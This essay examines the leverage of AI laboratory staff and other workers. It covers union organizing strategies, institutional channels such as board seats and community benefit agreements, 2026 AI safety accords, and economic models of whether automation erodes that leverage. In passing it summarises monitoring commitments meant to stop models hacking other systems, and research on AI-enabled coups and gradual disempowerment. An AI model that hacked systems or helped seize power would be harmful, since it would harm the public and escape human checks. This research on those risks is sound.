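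New Politics' *Chicago teachers* reports that in the union's 2012 strike vote, 23,780 of its 26,502 members voted yes, 482 voted no and 2,240 did not vote. The union needed 19,877 yes votes. It won 98 percent of those who voted and 90 percent of all members, and the teachers went on strike that September.

The campaign does not deserve all the credit, since the teachers were already angry about a longer school day without extra pay. But the figures do show that the size of a crowd can be misleading. About 6,000 people joined a rally a few weeks before the vote, less than a quarter of the number of members.

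In November 2015, the Chicago Teachers Union held a practice vote. About 95 percent of members took part and 97 percent of those, or about 92 percent of all members, said they would act if necessary (Superville, *Chicago Teachers Union Says Members Are Willing to Strike*, 2015). In the real vote a month later, 88 percent of all members voted to authorize a strike (Jacobin, *Won't Back Down*, 2015). The practice vote was a good predictor of the real one, even though its questions reportedly never used the word "strike."

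### Turning supporters into leaders

While McAlevey looks for people who already have influence, the political scientist Hahrie Han studied how organizations help people acquire it. For *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), she chose two national organizations, one in health and one in environmental politics, whose local chapters run themselves. She told Good Authority that she compared pairs of chapters that worked on the same issue, in similar communities and with similar people, but where one chapter was better at getting people involved.

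Han found three approaches. "Lone wolves" did most of the work themselves. Mobilizers tried to get as many people as possible to do something easy, such as sign a petition. According to The Commons Library's *How Organizations Develop Activists*, organizers gave volunteers work that brought them into contact with one another, let them make some decisions, and showed them how their part fitted into the whole. The most active chapters combined mobilizing with organizing.

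Comparing similar chapters makes it less likely that the local population explains the difference. But Han did not assign the approaches at random, so a chapter may have organized well because it had talented leaders. She also measured involvement, not whether the chapters won. And her volunteers did not risk their jobs, whereas employees who strike might.

For staff at an AI laboratory, her findings suggest asking new supporters to map their own teams and decide how to approach them. Forwarding a petition link would add signatures but teach the supporters very little.

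### The case for moving fast

Piven doubts that a movement has to win a majority first. In Engler's *Frances Fox Piven on Polarization as a Tool for Social Change*, she accepts that agitators will drive some groups away, because the divisions they cause push politicians to offer concessions.

*Poor People's Movements* suggests that disruption can happen quickly because it requires many people to act, but not to join anything or attend meetings. Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference moved from city to city, staging confrontations and leaving little local organization behind. Critics saw this as a weakness. Piven and Cloward reply that King was trying to make the federal government respond, and that the strategy helped produce the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

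Piven and Cloward give little advice on how to start a mass protest, and they think organizers have limited control over when one happens. Mark and Paul Engler, who write about social movements, are more hopeful. They argue in Truthout that activists can learn to recognize when the public is ready, stage acts of civil disobedience that attract others, and escalate once a protest is growing.

A fast campaign can work where nearly everyone already agrees, as happened at OpenAI in 2023. But it gives organizers little time to persuade people who disagree, and researchers disagree a good deal about military work and slowing AI development.

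McAlevey objects to treating a small protest as a strike, though she accepts that some emergencies call for mobilizing. She calls the Fight for $15 campaign for higher fast-food pay worthwhile, but says that one worker surrounded by activists at a press conference has only "pretend power."

### What the method costs

Deep organizing is slow. In Los Angeles, a group of reform-minded teachers won control of their union in 2014 and used structure tests to find the schools where support was weakest. When 34,000 teachers went on strike in January 2019, they won their demands within six days, after more than four years of preparation. AI researchers may not have that long if their employers succeed in automating much of their work.

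The method also needs people who know how to use it. Moody, reviewing McAlevey's books, argues that there will never be enough professional organizers to rebuild the labor movement. He points out that in Chicago and Los Angeles, teachers with no formal training organized themselves and took over their unions before hiring full-time organizers. His objection to relying on staff is convincing, but it doesn't apply to charting or structure tests, which employees can learn to run themselves.

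Swerdlow (2021), in *What Method of Organizing?*, objects to McAlevey's choice of leaders. She argues that people who hang back and have management's favor may not be reliable in a long fight, and she thinks McAlevey passes over the committed activists who built the unions of the 1930s. She also asks why a popular colleague would take such a risk for an organizer who has no position or resources to offer.

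One of McAlevey's successes supports part of this criticism. Her union had signed up 70 percent of the workers at the hospital company Catholic Healthcare West in 2006, but in 2008 it barely survived two votes on whether to remove it. Swerdlow blames leaders who had lost touch with members and abolished the formal grievance procedure. But a rival union was also campaigning against McAlevey's, so the case is better evidence that majority support can fade than that organic leaders caused the decline.

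### What a letter and a 98 percent vote reveal

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement had more than 1,200 signers from nearly a dozen companies, or roughly 100 per company on average. Suppose that 100 signers work at a laboratory with 2,000 technical staff, and that 25 of those signers would stop work. If they belong to 20 different teams, their colleagues can probably cover for them.

Now suppose the same laboratory has a team of 40 engineers who keep its training systems running, and 30 of them would stop work. That is only five more people than the 25, but it is 75 percent of a team that everyone training a model depends on. A list of 1,200 names could include all 30 engineers or none, so the laboratory cannot tell from the length of the list how much it has to lose.

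The 98 percent vote among Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at Google DeepMind is also hard to interpret, in this case because the percentage does not show how many people voted. The next table shows what 98 percent would mean for different hypothetical membership sizes in a bargaining unit of 1,000 to 1,200 people.

| CWU members | Turnout | Yes votes | Share of a unit of 1,000 | Share of a unit of 1,200 |
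|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 98 | 10% | 8% |
| 400 | 50% | 196 | 20% | 16% |
| 400 | 100% | 392 | 39% | 33% |
| 800 | 100% | 784 | 78% | 65% |

Chicago's teachers also voted 98 percent in favor, but they published how many members did not vote. At DeepMind, the same percentage could mean support from a tenth of the staff or from most of them. Support among non-members could add to these figures, but requesting recognition does not commit anyone to strike. Organizers would need between 900 and 1,080 people to reach McAlevey's threshold for a strike.

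### A structure test in a laboratory

Organizers at a laboratory could begin by charting one team whose work many others need. They would ask its members whom they turn to when a training run fails, and whose opinion they trust when the company announces something controversial. These may be different people. The table uses invented figures again to show how a series of tests might go in the team of 40.

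| Action | Risk | People who take part |
|---|---|---|
| Attend a lunchtime meeting away from the office | Low | 34 |
| Sign a petition to the laboratory's head by name | Moderate | 29 |
| Deliver the petition together | Higher | 24 |
| Sign a pledge to stop work on a set date | Highest | 21 |

The first meeting suggests 85 percent support, but only 53 percent would pledge to strike. The organizers should wait and find out what worries the 13 who came but would not sign the pledge. They also need to identify all 19 people who did not sign. If these include the few engineers who can restart a failed run, training could continue even if everyone who signed stayed home.

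The organizers could hold back the petition until most of the team had signed, so that management never saw a list of only five names. They would be wise to run the early tests outside working hours, since they could lose their legal protection over even a brief stoppage.

### Do a dozen specialists need a majority?

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that a dozen top researchers could make a company negotiate without a majority. He does not expect unions at AI companies to seek official majority status, partly because he thinks that status would restrict their campaigning on causes beyond the workplace.

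The 1936–37 Flint strike gives some support for acting before a majority has joined. Moody writes that the union began with a minority, won recognition, and then recruited the majority, though he does not claim that this would work today. But the Flint strikers occupied the plant, so General Motors could not simply replace them. Researchers who walk out leave their code and notes with colleagues who may be able to continue the work.

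A small group is therefore much stronger with other employees' support. California port watchmen, for example, had leverage because dockworkers were likely to honor their picket line. Twelve researchers could test for similar support by asking their colleagues to promise publicly not to replace them during a strike, although American law may not protect colleagues who keep doing their own jobs but refuse to do the strikers' work.

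If the researchers lack a majority, the company also has no legal duty to bargain with them. Managers can say the group does not speak for the staff. Even if the company agrees to something, there may be nobody left to enforce it once a few of the twelve change jobs.

How much this matters depends on the demand. A dozen irreplaceable people might persuade their company to allow an outside safety test of one model, because the test would be a small burden on the company and almost none on their colleagues. If they demanded a halt to development, colleagues who owned shares would have a financial reason to help the company carry on without them.

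## Do institutional channels organize this leverage or dissipate it?

A recognized union, a court or a regulator could enforce a company's promise long after the researchers who won it have left. But Piven and Cloward argue in *Poor People's Movements* (1977) that a movement that builds a lasting organization usually loses the power that won the promise. This loss, called dissipation, happens when people put their energy into meetings, procedures and consultation and stop causing disruption.

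### How a hearing can end a protest

Organizers usually want a permanent organization with many members. They expect it to pool people's small resources, use them intelligently, and keep people active after the excitement passes. But the organization has to keep winning concessions for its members or they will leave, and Piven and Cloward think poor people can rarely force enough concessions to keep them.

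Officials who fear strikes or riots seek out whatever organizations have appeared and invite them to air their grievances. The organizations' leaders conclude that being organized has made them influential, when the officials are responding to the unrest. "When workers erupted in strikes, organizers collected dues cards," Piven and Cloward complain. An organization that relies on officials for money and access also has a reason to discourage further disruption. After the unrest ends, the officials lose interest, and the organization either collapses or survives by becoming useful to them.

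Piven and Cloward don't think a concession is enough to end a protest, because it also shows that protest works. They think what comes with the concession matters more. When American industrial workers won the right to unionize in the 1930s, they also got grievance procedures, which their leaders encouraged them to use instead of sit-down strikes.

A concession can also win over a movement's sympathizers without helping its members. In the 1930s the Townsend Movement demanded a pension of $200 a month for old people and collected about 25 million signatures. The Social Security Act of 1935 created pensions for people who were still working, with the first payments due about seven years later. Piven and Cloward say the act satisfied the public that the government had acted but gave Townsend's supporters nothing. That is a little too harsh, because the act also helped states pay relief to old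 people in need.

When a movement loses its disruptive power, it may lose some concessions and keep others. Officials cut relief for the unemployed once protests subsided, although many still had no work, but workers kept the right to join unions. Piven and Cloward argue that concessions tend to last if powerful groups can accept them, and that industrialists found unions helped them manage their workforce. Fred Block's review in Logos adds that the labor protections of the 1930s can still help new campaigns.

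### Can an organization keep disruption going?

The sociologists William Gamson and Emilie Schmeidler replied in *Organizing the Poor* (1984) that organization can sustain disruption. Gamson had already studied 53 American protest groups, the same ones Steedly and Foley analyzed. He found that groups with a written constitution, a membership list and several internal levels succeeded more often than looser groups. So did groups willing to use disruptive methods. A group that is already doing well may find it easier to draw up a constitution, so the first finding does not prove that formal organization helps.

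Piven and Cloward's argument also has a problem with cause and effect. They write that insurgency "is always short-lived." If so, most protests would have ended even if no one had recruited dues-paying members, and an organization that formed late may get the blame for a decline it did not cause.

In their answer to Gamson and Schmeidler, Cloward and Piven said they recommended disruption to people who had little other power. They had never opposed all coordination. Their 1978 introduction to the paperback edition says that they were criticizing the mass-membership bureaucracy, and that unions had lasted and protected workers' interests. They attributed the unions' success to workers' position in mass-production industries, which most poor people do not share. Samsung's chip workers have a similar position, and top researchers are also hard to replace, so the argument against permanent organizations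 is weaker for them than for the welfare recipients of the 1960s.

Peasant unions in Costa Rica provide examples of both outcomes. Anderson (1991), in *Mixed Blessings*, drew on interviews with more than 100 members of three unions. One of them, UPANacional, pledged to stay within the law, gave its members access to the national health plan and negotiated with the state for emergency loans. Nearly all the members she interviewed a second time thought the union provided significant benefits, but she treats it as a case of co-optation, in which a state controls a group by winning it over. A second union, UPAGRA, supported peasants who occupied land. When the authorities burned the occupiers' crops and possessions, UPAGRA persuaded local businesses to give or lend them food and money. Without an organization, the occupiers would have struggled to hold out after such a loss.

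SAG-AFTRA, the union of American film and television actors, is a large, permanent organization with paid staff, and it still called a long strike. Its members struck for 118 days in 2023 and won the union's first contract protections concerning AI, according to Rutgers' *How Labor Movements May Help Rebalance Power in the Technology Sector*. Emma May and Britt Paris, whose study Rutgers describes, also found that AI's unclear status as a subject of bargaining under American labor law holds unions back. The protections expire with the contract, so the actors will need to be able to strike again to keep them.

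### What board seats and works councils change

Some European countries give employees a permanent channel by law, so researchers can measure its effects. Until August 1994, German stock corporations generally had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. A reform then removed the requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for older ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared corporations founded shortly before and shortly after the reform. The board seats had no effect on wages or on the share of income that went to workers. If anything, companies with employees on the board invested more.

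Since 1991, Finland has required companies with at least 150 employees to offer employees representation on boards or advisory councils. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2021), in *Voice at Work*, compared companies affected by this law with others, before and after it took effect. Productivity rose slightly, but workers were no less likely to quit, and their pay, health and job security improved only slightly, if at all. Interviews and surveys in the study suggest that the representatives mainly passed on information.

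These are good studies, and they seem to show that a board seat is worth little by itself, since the other members can outvote workers who hold a third of the seats. But the studies do not test the dissipation claim directly, because they did not include companies where workers were threatening to strike and accepted seats instead. German and Finnish workers also had strong unions, which may already have won most of what a board seat could add.

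A German works council, a body elected by the employees of one workplace, has a stronger but narrower power. An employer needs its consent to introduce technology that monitors staff, and if the two sides disagree, a conciliation board decides. The council may not call a strike, though a union can. At an AI laboratory's German office, a works council could delay software that tracked employees' work, but it could not veto a military contract.

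### Four tests of a channel

An institutional channel may strengthen one group and weaken another, depending partly on whether people can still refuse after they start using it. American union contracts, for example, usually ban strikes while they are in force, often in return for arbitration of grievances. It also matters whether the channel covers the subject of the dispute. A channel for negotiating holidays may not help a group in a dispute over weapons.

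The third question is whether anybody outside the company can enforce a promise. If nobody can, the promise depends on the company's goodwill or on the threat that produced it. The last question is whether people stay involved after a concession, since they may have to defend it, as SK Hynix's workers did with their cash bonuses.

The table gives rough answers for the main channels in AI development.

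| Channel | Can people still refuse? | Does it cover the dispute? | Who can enforce it? | Does participation last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union recognition at DeepMind | Yes, within strike law | Pay, hours and holidays, but not military contracts | Courts can enforce the bargaining procedure, but usually not the agreement | Too early to tell |
| Samsung's profit-sharing deal | Yes, on matters it does not settle | Yes, since the dispute was about bonuses | The union, as long as profits meet the targets | About 18,000 people left the largest union |
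| Binding local ballot | Yes, for each project the rule covers | Yes | Courts, unless state law overrides the rule | Needed only when somebody tries to change the rule |
| Community benefit agreement | Usually not, for groups that promise to support the project | Local jobs, money and nuisance, but not whether to build | Courts, at the request of a group that signed | Needed for years, to check compliance |
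| Laboratory's internal reporting channel | Yes, at the usual legal risk | Some safety dangers and breaches of rules | Mostly the company | Each person reports alone |
| White House Accord | Yes, but staff are not a party to it | Safety controls, but not the pace of development | Nobody | Only company leaders and officials take part |

### Union recognition and profit sharing

If the Central Arbitration Committee orders Google to recognize the unions at DeepMind, and the two sides cannot agree on how to bargain, the committee can impose a procedure that a court will enforce. Google would then have to meet the unions, but it would not have to agree to anything or discuss the military contracts that prompted the organizing drive.

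Piven and Cloward would expect the workers' leverage to dissipate in this situation. Organizers could spend a year negotiating holidays while the people who joined because of Gaza lost interest. But pay talks might attract colleagues who don't care about military work, and a larger union could make a more serious threat to strike. The outcome probably depends on whether the organizers keep testing support for action over military work after they win recognition.

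According to Steinhorn, the organizers were partly inspired by a "faceless" student movement in Serbia that had no single leader. A company dissipates workers' leverage largely through their leaders, whom it can flatter, promote or invite to meetings, so a group without leaders should be harder to co-opt. But someone has to negotiate with Google, so recognition of the union would create leaders. Employees also told Steinhorn that the bad publicity after Sofia Liguori's resignation may have made management more cautious with the union. If they are right, pressure from outside any formal channel has helped the people trying to create one.

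Samsung's workers traded their strike threat for a lasting rule on bonuses, the subject they cared about. But the deal is a setback for people who want chip workers to influence how AI is used.

### Ballots and community benefit agreements

A binding ballot measure is the clearest case of a channel that preserves leverage. If a town's voters cap new data centers at 25 megawatts, a developer who wants 500 has to get the rule changed, and opponents don't have to keep organizing in the meantime. With a six-month moratorium, opponents have to organize again when it expires. An advisory vote is weaker than either because officials can still approve the project.

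A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises benefits to local people, usually in return for their support. A well-known early example came from the 2001 expansion of the district around the Staples Center arena in Los Angeles. According to *Community Benefits Agreements* (Gross, LeRoy and Janis-Aparicio, 2005), the developer needed city approvals and subsidies, and a coalition of neighborhood groups and unions could have delayed them. In return for the coalition's promise to support the project, the developer agreed to at least $1 million for parks, a goal of paying a living wage in 70 percent of the jobs, and affordable rents in 20 percent of the new housing.

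The coalition got promises it could enforce in court, which a protest alone would not have produced. But it also gave up its power to obstruct the project, so it had to get everything it wanted into the contract before signing. A developer has much less to fear from its neighbors after construction, so a good agreement needs penalties for missed targets and someone with the time to check whether the targets are met.

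Data center developers can usually afford such promises. In Saline Township, Michigan, the board refused to rezone land for a data center, the developer sued, and the township settled. The settlement provided about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and a community fund, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the project's $16 billion cost. The township was in a weak position because it might have lost the lawsuit, but the amount also shows how little a developer can pay to end a dispute. The settlement helped residents who wanted better fire protection, but it let the data center go ahead over the objections of others.

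### Reporting a concern inside a laboratory

California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report dangers and requires large AI developers to let them report anonymously. The company must give whoever files a report monthly updates on its investigation and share reports with its directors at least every quarter. This gives directors information that managers might have preferred to keep from them, and creates a record that could matter in a later lawsuit.

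Internal reporting does not give the employee any say in the decision. The company investigates itself, and an anonymous reporter can't easily find out whether 30 colleagues have reported the same thing. Andreas Kirsch's complaint about DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism got a result only after he and Liguori went public. An internal report is most useful to a group that has agreed beforehand what it will do if managers ignore it.

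### The promises of September 2026

Several laboratories made new safety promises in September 2026, less than two months after the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. On September 12, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for embedded evaluators (outside experts who work inside a laboratory and check its safety), industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

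On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, for instance to stop them from hacking other systems. Each also agreed to have an internal team check that monitoring, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems.

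The companies have wide discretion over how they do this. The Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose an auditor that suits it, and none of the four commitments limits how fast a company may develop more capable models. The Accord allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A law could make the promises enforceable, but the vice president said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

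In early December, officials met the companies and agreed on dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. The dates are progress, since the Accord was vague and a missed date is easy to notice. But so far the companies have mostly agreed on a schedule, and there is no penalty for missing it.

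The promise of embedded evaluators is separate, and the December dates do not clearly cover it. An auditor might visit once a year and read what the company provides, while an embedded evaluator should be able to watch a training run as it happens. After OpenAI's October firings, Scott Alexander was still suggesting that employees demand a date for hiring independent evaluators, which he would have had little reason to do if the laboratories had already set one.

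There is little evidence that the staff statement led to these promises, although it came first. Amodei had signed the statement himself, so it was hardly a threat to him. In June, a month before the statement, Trump had already ordered a voluntary system for examining new models before release, apparently because of cybersecurity risks. Crowell & Moring also mention rising public concern and growing calls for regulation, which gave the companies a reason to volunteer for something milder. The statement may have added to this pressure, but nobody had threatened to stop work.

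Employees could still use the promises. Staff at the six companies will be among the first to know whether an auditor has arrived and what the auditor is allowed to see. Employees who had already organized could announce that they would stop work on the next major training run if the auditor was not in place by a certain date. That would give the Accord a means of enforcement that its signers left out, although American law might not protect these employees from being fired.

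## Does automation remove the leverage?

Employees can enforce a laboratory's promises by threatening to stop work, but only while the laboratory needs them. An AI system that does their work would be an alternative in Emerson's sense. The mills that replaced England's hand-loom weavers still needed other workers, but several writers argue that AI could end the need for human workers in general.

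### Theories of lost leverage

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they cannot run without human participation. People influence these institutions deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting, but also just by taking part, since companies need staff and customers, and states need taxpayers. In the United States, about 60 percent of economic output goes to labor, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of output.

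If AI systems did most of the work, employers could replace strikers with them, and boycotters would have less income to withhold. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies' profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues don't think this requires a sudden jump in what AI can do. Each company would hand over more work to AI because its competitors had done so, and would have a reason to spend some of its profits on influencing the politicians who might stop it.

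*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares the effect of automation to the "resource curse." Some governments funded by oil or minerals neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing citizens' labor. Drago and Laine expect AI to give powerful people the same reason to stop investing in everyone else. The comparison suggests this outcome isn't inevitable. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its citizens have shared in the proceeds.

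Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply a similar argument to armed force in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed soldiers and officials to obey, and sometimes they have refused. In August 1991, Soviet commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Military AI systems that obeyed a single leader would remove this check. The paper recommends that developers build AI systems that refuse to help with a coup.

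These arguments are about incentives, and they mostly concern AI far more capable than today's. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A refusal to cooperate by researchers, chip workers or towns could be one such interruption.

### How much of the work can AI do?

Laboratories have already automated part of the rating that annotators used to do, and they are now automating research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, though people still supervise the work counted as led by Claude. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an outside rater might get a different figure. The company also said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it adopted in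 May, but that is little evidence of who decided what the code should do.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern." It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. A system like this can make a researcher much more productive, but it would be a poor replacement if she went on strike.

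The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that research is speeding up as much as the laboratories suggest. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering in two case studies, but the original researchers rejected both results. Although two cases are very few, they suggest that a laboratory could cover for striking engineers more easily than for the people who judge whether results are good.

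Chip designers have used automated tools for decades. Google says its AlphaChip system, which arranges the components on a chip, has helped design several generations of its AI processors, although some outside researchers dispute how much it improves on older methods. Engineers still decide what a chip should do, check the design and find out why a sample fails. If they miss a mistake, a corrected chip takes months to make. A strike by these engineers would delay the next generation of chips, but fabs could keep producing the current one.

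On building sites, robots do a few repetitive jobs. Hilti's Jaibot drills holes in ceilings, and a Dusty Robotics machine prints floor plans onto concrete. Electricians and pipefitters still connect cables, join pipes in cramped spaces and test the systems. Developers can also order factory-assembled power and cooling equipment, but this mostly moves the work to other people.

Humans may keep doing physical work for much longer than research. Moravec's paradox is the observation that reasoning is often easier to automate than movement and perception. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) presents an illustrative economic model in which machines can do all cognitive work after about 11.5 years but all physical work only after about 92. For much of the time in between, workers in the model still receive about half of all income. The dates depend on the numbers chosen for the example,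 so they are not a forecast. But if the order is right, researchers could lose their leverage decades before electricians do.

### Could the remaining human work become a bottleneck?

Automation can also make the remaining human work more valuable. According to MIT lecture slides (2026), automating a task first reduces the demand for labor, but may then raise wages because the remaining human tasks become more productive. This second effect is weak when the machine is hardly better than the worker it replaces.

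In AI research, much depends on how well compute can make up for missing researchers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. A low σ means that a laboratory needs both inputs together, and a high σ means that it can use more of one in place of the other. A standard formula, here with equal weights, is:

Output = (½ × compute^r + ½ × labor^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

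Compute, labor and output all equal 1 in normal times. Suppose 90 percent of researchers withdraw, so labor falls to 0.1. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1, and output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 10), or about 18 percent of normal. If σ is 2, then r is ½, and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.316)², or about 43 percent of normal.

The result also depends on the weight given to each input. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a σ of 1 and gives cognitive labor a weight of 0.7, based on labor's share of American research spending. With those values, the same walkout would reduce output to about 20 percent of its original level. The model's other input is physical labor and equipment of every kind, so the model fits research in general better than it fits an AI laboratory.

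Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got two conflicting estimates of σ for AI research, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model compares labor with raw compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and laboratories used far more of it per employee, so the model gives an estimate of 2.58.

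Their second model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive as the models grew, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, neither input can replace the other. With equal weights, the walkout would leave about 46 percent of output under the first estimate and 10 percent if σ is zero.

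Neither estimate is reliable enough to predict the effect of a strike. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every laboratory used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Their headcounts include people who do no research. They also studied changes over several years, which a laboratory can adjust to more easily than a sudden walkout.

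In both cases the laboratory would lose more than half its research output, but only because people were doing all the research labor. AI systems that do research would add to the labor that remains after people withdraw. Suppose these systems do three quarters of all research labor before the withdrawal and can do anything the people can. If 90 percent of the people then withdrew, total research labor would fall by only 22.5 percent. The table gives the output that would remain.

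| Elasticity between compute and labor (σ) | People do all the research labor | AI does three quarters of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 87% |
| 1 | 32% | 88% |
| 2 | 43% | 88% |

In the last column, the elasticity hardly matters because AI replaces the researchers directly, but only if AI can do every task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI becoming cheaper to run from AI becoming able to do tasks that only people could do before. It treats research tasks as complements, so a shortage of one kind of work holds back the rest.

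Suppose that AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, only human researchers can do the other 10 percent, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. If 90 percent of the researchers withdrew, output would fall to 1 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 10), or about 53 percent of its previous level. If only 1 percent of tasks needed people, the same withdrawal would reduce output only to about 92 percent. In this example, the researchers would lose leverage if AI became able to do more of the tasks, but not if it just became cheaper.

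The few people who did the remaining tasks could coordinate more easily than a whole research staff would. But colleagues who had lost their own tasks to AI might be available to replace them. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) think AI could reduce the value of most people's expertise while raising the value of a few's, and that it could also help more people with suitable training do expert work. The first outcome would give a few researchers great leverage, while the second would give employers more people to choose from.

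Automating research also does little to reduce the leverage of a town or a utility. A laboratory that replaces researchers with AI still needs permission to build, and it may need more chips and electricity. Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies can use their growing wealth to influence policy, so this leverage could weaken later.

### Will workers train their replacements?

Many AI systems learn a job from records of people doing it, so workers may be able to delay automation by withholding what they know. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) models this as bargaining that takes place over time. Suppose a worker produces 100 a year and can bargain for half of what the company would lose without her, so she earns 50. If an AI system trained on last year's records can produce 60 in her place, the company would lose only 40 without her, and her wage falls to 20.

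She could protect some of her wage by hiding what she knows. If the AI system could then produce only 20, she would earn 40. But this fails if her colleagues reveal the same knowledge, because the company can train the system on their records instead. Cullen and colleagues show that letting each worker sell her own data has a similar problem, since every sale weakens the other workers' position. If the workers bargain together and can withhold all their data at once, the problem disappears. The model leaves out disagreements within the group, which a real union would have to deal with.

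The same researchers later tested whether people would give up money to withhold data. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes the experiment, which had 971 participants from the survey platform Prolific. Half of them, chosen at random, watched a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of people's work, including their survey answers. The others watched a similar video that didn't mention this. Of those told about AI training, 41 percent refused to share their past survey data for a $10 bonus, compared with 25 percent of the others.

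The random assignment makes this good evidence that knowing about AI training caused some of the refusals. But 59 percent of the informed group still took the money. Answering surveys on Prolific also differs from a main job, where refusing could anger a manager. Cullen and colleagues cite a survey of American companies in which 90 percent of those that collected data on their workers did not let them opt out.

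An earlier experiment by the same researchers found a much weaker effect. In early 2025, they showed similar videos to 1,039 American workers and asked for permission to use that day's answers to develop AI. Most people in both groups agreed, and the informed group was about 3 percent less willing, a barely significant difference. Informed workers also asked for $13 more to take a long follow-up survey, but only $4 more when the researchers reminded them that other people's data might be used instead. The $13 difference could be due to chance, but the pattern fits the model's prediction about workers who refuse alone.

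In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), professionals in sales, marketing, management and human resources completed a simulated work task, then decided whether to let others reuse what they had written. When the users would be AI systems, 23 of 30 people agreed, compared with 30 of 31 when the users would be human professionals. The sample is small, and most people were willing to share with AI.

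Many people may never learn enough to object. In an experiment described by the Social Science Research Council, most participants agreed to let their choices train AI, but most did not read the information about the training. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about it.

### Act early or wait?

Lovely argues that AI researchers will lose their leverage before everyone else, because their employers are trying hardest to automate research. He wants them to use it while they still have it, and some union campaigners at the laboratories also say time is running out. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British research institute IPPR, argues more broadly for strengthening workers' position now. It proposes requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and to consult their staff, or even negotiate with them, before introducing it.

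Expecting to be replaced makes some people act early. SAG-AFTRA's actors, for example, struck while studios still needed them and won limits on using recordings to create AI copies of them. But in a survey published by the American union CWA, 36 percent of data workers thought they were training AI to replace their own jobs, and they were still doing the work. People who need next month's pay and are easy to replace may see the danger but have no way to act on it.

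Employers might wait for the technology instead of settling, but this depends on what the workers want. Suppose they want a raise that would cost a laboratory $10 million a month, and they can sustain a strike for three months, at a cost to the laboratory of $60 million a month. If the laboratory expects AI to replace them in two years, the raise would cost $240 million and the strike $180 million, so it should wait. If it expects to replace them in six months, the raise would cost $60 million, so it should settle.

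Now suppose the workers want a permanent limit on military contracts, which would cost the laboratory $150 million however long they stay. If AI is six months from replacing them, the laboratory should agree, because a three-month strike would cost $180 million, but if AI is only one month away, it should refuse, because the strike could cost only $60 million before AI took over. Workers who want a lasting limit therefore have to act sooner than those who want more pay. They also need a court or regulator to enforce the limit, because they can't strike once AI has replaced them.

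An employer may exaggerate how soon automation will arrive in order to discourage a strike, or may be wrong about the date. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to spend less on training people for work that AI might soon do, a pattern they call "anticipatory disinvestment." If automation arrives late, a laboratory that has stopped hiring junior researchers will have fewer people to replace its experienced ones, so the experienced researchers will have more leverage than before.
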